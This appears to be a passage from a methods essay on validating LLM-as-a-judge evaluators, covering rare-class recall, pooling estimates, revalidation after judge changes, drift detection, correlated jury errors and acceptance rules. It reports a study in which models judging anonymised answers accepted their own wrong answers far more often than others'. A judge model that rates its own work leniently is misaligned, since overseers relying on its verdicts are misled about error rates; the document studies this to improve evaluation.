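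When an evaluator estimates the same effect in several families, the largest estimate needs the same correction that Reynolds applied to the three judges. The method is called partial pooling:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average

w = (spread of true effects)² ÷ [(spread of true effects)² + (standard error)²]

Suppose recall rises by 26 points between the small and large models of one family, with a standard error of 8 points. The average rise across families is 10 points, and the true rises have a standard deviation of 6 points. Then *w* is 36/100, and the pooled estimate is 0.36 × 26 + 0.64 × 10, or about 16 points.

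Two or three families are too few to estimate the spread of true effects well, so the answer depends partly on the spread the evaluator assumes. Reynolds, who had three judges, checked that the result held when the assumed spread was halved or doubled.

### Finding out why a judge's recall is low

If a judge has very low recall, its label counts will show whether it hardly ever uses the rare label. The evaluator should then test whether a different prompt makes the judge use the label more often. The evaluator could let the judge reason first, ask about the rare class in a separate yes-or-no question, or give the labels neutral names. Every judge should get the new prompt, not just the one that failed, and the evaluator should check false alarms as well as recall.

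*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of a set of research proposals the same score. The model still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still at least 42% below the previous model version's. Its scores on code reviews did not cluster this way. So part of the failure was in how the model turned its assessment into a score for this task, and a test of general ability would probably have missed it.

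A judge can also have low recall because the mistakes in the responses are hard to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent solution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. To separate this effect from the judge's ability, every judge should label rare items from every tested model, and the report should give recall for each pair of judge and model.

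Rare items that a judge wrote itself need a separate row. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without saying who had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it. At those odds, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of its own.

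### Revalidating after the judge changes

When an evaluator replaces the judge and the reported rate changes, the cause could be the tested models or the new judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* calls this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". To resolve it, the evaluator can have both judges label the same stored responses and compare their labels with human labels before using the new judge for anything else.

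It is hard to guess whether an upgraded judge will be more lenient or stricter. Zhang and Yang studied three upgrades and found that Qwen became more lenient, while the new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more generous to strong ones. They suggest checking the new judge with about 200 calls on a small stored set of items. If it gives most items the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If it ranks the items differently, the old items should be rescored with the new judge. If its scores have only shifted up or down, recalibration may be enough.

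That check needs changes for a rare class. One of its warning signs is that more than half of the scores are identical, but an excellent judge would also produce that pattern if 95% of the items were safe. The stored set therefore needs many rare items. Zhang and Yang's set had 12 proposals chosen for their flaws, and a judge that caught all 12 could still have a miss rate of up to 22%. A small set can also understate a change. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave scores on different sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the stored proposals, but for 33% of a larger collection.

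A provider can also update a judge without telling its users. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) detects such updates by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. New responses can't affect those scores, so if the scores shift, the judge has changed. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trial runs. Its statistical test stays valid however often someone checks the results, whereas an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where the judge had not changed.

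In a related experiment, Yitao Li simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, but one that tracked each topic separately did. For the same reason, the rare items in the stored set need their own record.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people because users, policies or the cases it sees have changed. A fixed set can't show this, so evaluators also need to label some recent responses.

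### Why a jury is not a substitute

Voting among several judges does not remove the need to choose good ones, because judges often make the same mistakes, as they did on the student programs. A common approximation for the number of independent votes is

effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. Mixing families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones.

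Repeated votes from one model help even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar items with one vote and 48.2% with five.

For a rare class, the evaluator should look only at the judges' errors on items in that class. In the example with 60 unsafe responses, independent judges with the same recalls would have had about nine misses in common. These two had 15, so combining their votes can catch at most 45 unsafe responses. Flagging every response that either judge flags would catch all 45, but it would also include both judges' false alarms.

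### An acceptance rule for each class

These results can feed into a rule for accepting a new judge. The evaluator should set the numbers before seeing any results, according to how much harm a miss and a false alarm would do. For each class that matters, the rule could require that:

- the lower end of the interval for recall is above a stated minimum
- the upper end of the interval for the false-alarm rate is below a stated maximum
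- recall is not worse than the current judge's by more than a stated margin, such as five points, at the lower end of the interval for the difference.

The judge has to pass every condition for every class, so a good result on a common class can't make up for a bad one on a rare class. Medical statisticians use similar rules to test whether a new diagnostic test is acceptable on both sensitivity and specificity, as in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*.

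If the minimum recall were 50%, the stronger judge in the example would pass, with a lower limit of 57%, and the weaker one would fail, with 38%. To meet a minimum of 80% with 60 rare items, a judge would have to catch at least 55. Good judges will sometimes fail, especially when there are many conditions. A judge with a 90% chance of passing each of six independent conditions has only a 53% chance of passing them all.

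Reynolds dropped a rule that accepted a judge only if the lower end of the interval for its recall cleared a threshold, because the recall estimates that pass are too high on average. Reynolds is right about this bias, but the rule can still help keep out bad judges. Because of the bias, an evaluator should measure an accepted judge's recall again on new items and use the new estimate to correct a reported rate.

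### Whether the full test costs too much

Few teams may be able to afford all this, though running the judges is often the cheaper part. At the price Yitao Li gives for a strong judge, about $0.0016 for a short item, 12 judges could label 10,000 items for around $190. Long agent transcripts or extended reasoning could cost a hundred times as much. The cost of human labels is harder to reduce. If two people each spend a minute on each of 2,000 items, the labelling takes about 67 hours, and specialists may need far longer for each item.

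Several partial checks take less work, starting with the label counts. To choose between two judges, people can label just the items on which the judges disagree. McNemar's test uses only items from this set, so the evaluator can learn which judge catches more rare items and which raises more false alarms, but not what share of the rare class either judge catches.

Reusing labels saves more over time. When Nelson and colleagues compared 62 versions of a search system, pooling cut the cost of evaluation by a factor of up to 4.9. A model did the labelling, but the saving comes from the overlap between systems, so it should also apply to human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that keeps checking its judge by having people review about 300 items a week, drawn from each of the judge's possible decisions. These reviews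 found kinds of failure that did not show up in the agreement figures. But if 100 of the 300 were items the judge had passed, and 1% of those were misses, the team would find about one miss a week and would need months to estimate recall.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) describes a way to get more from a small labeling budget when errors are very rare. The method divides items into strata and samples more heavily from those that seem most likely to be errors. It helps less if the guesses about which items are errors are badly wrong.

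How much of the full test to run depends on how the judge will be used. A team that uses a judge to decide which transcripts to read first could reasonably choose one by labelling the transcripts on which the candidate judges disagree. A company that justifies releasing a model by citing a judge's low count of unsafe responses needs to know the judge's recall on that model's own responses, and none of the smaller checks can measure that without a labelled sample of the responses the judge passed.
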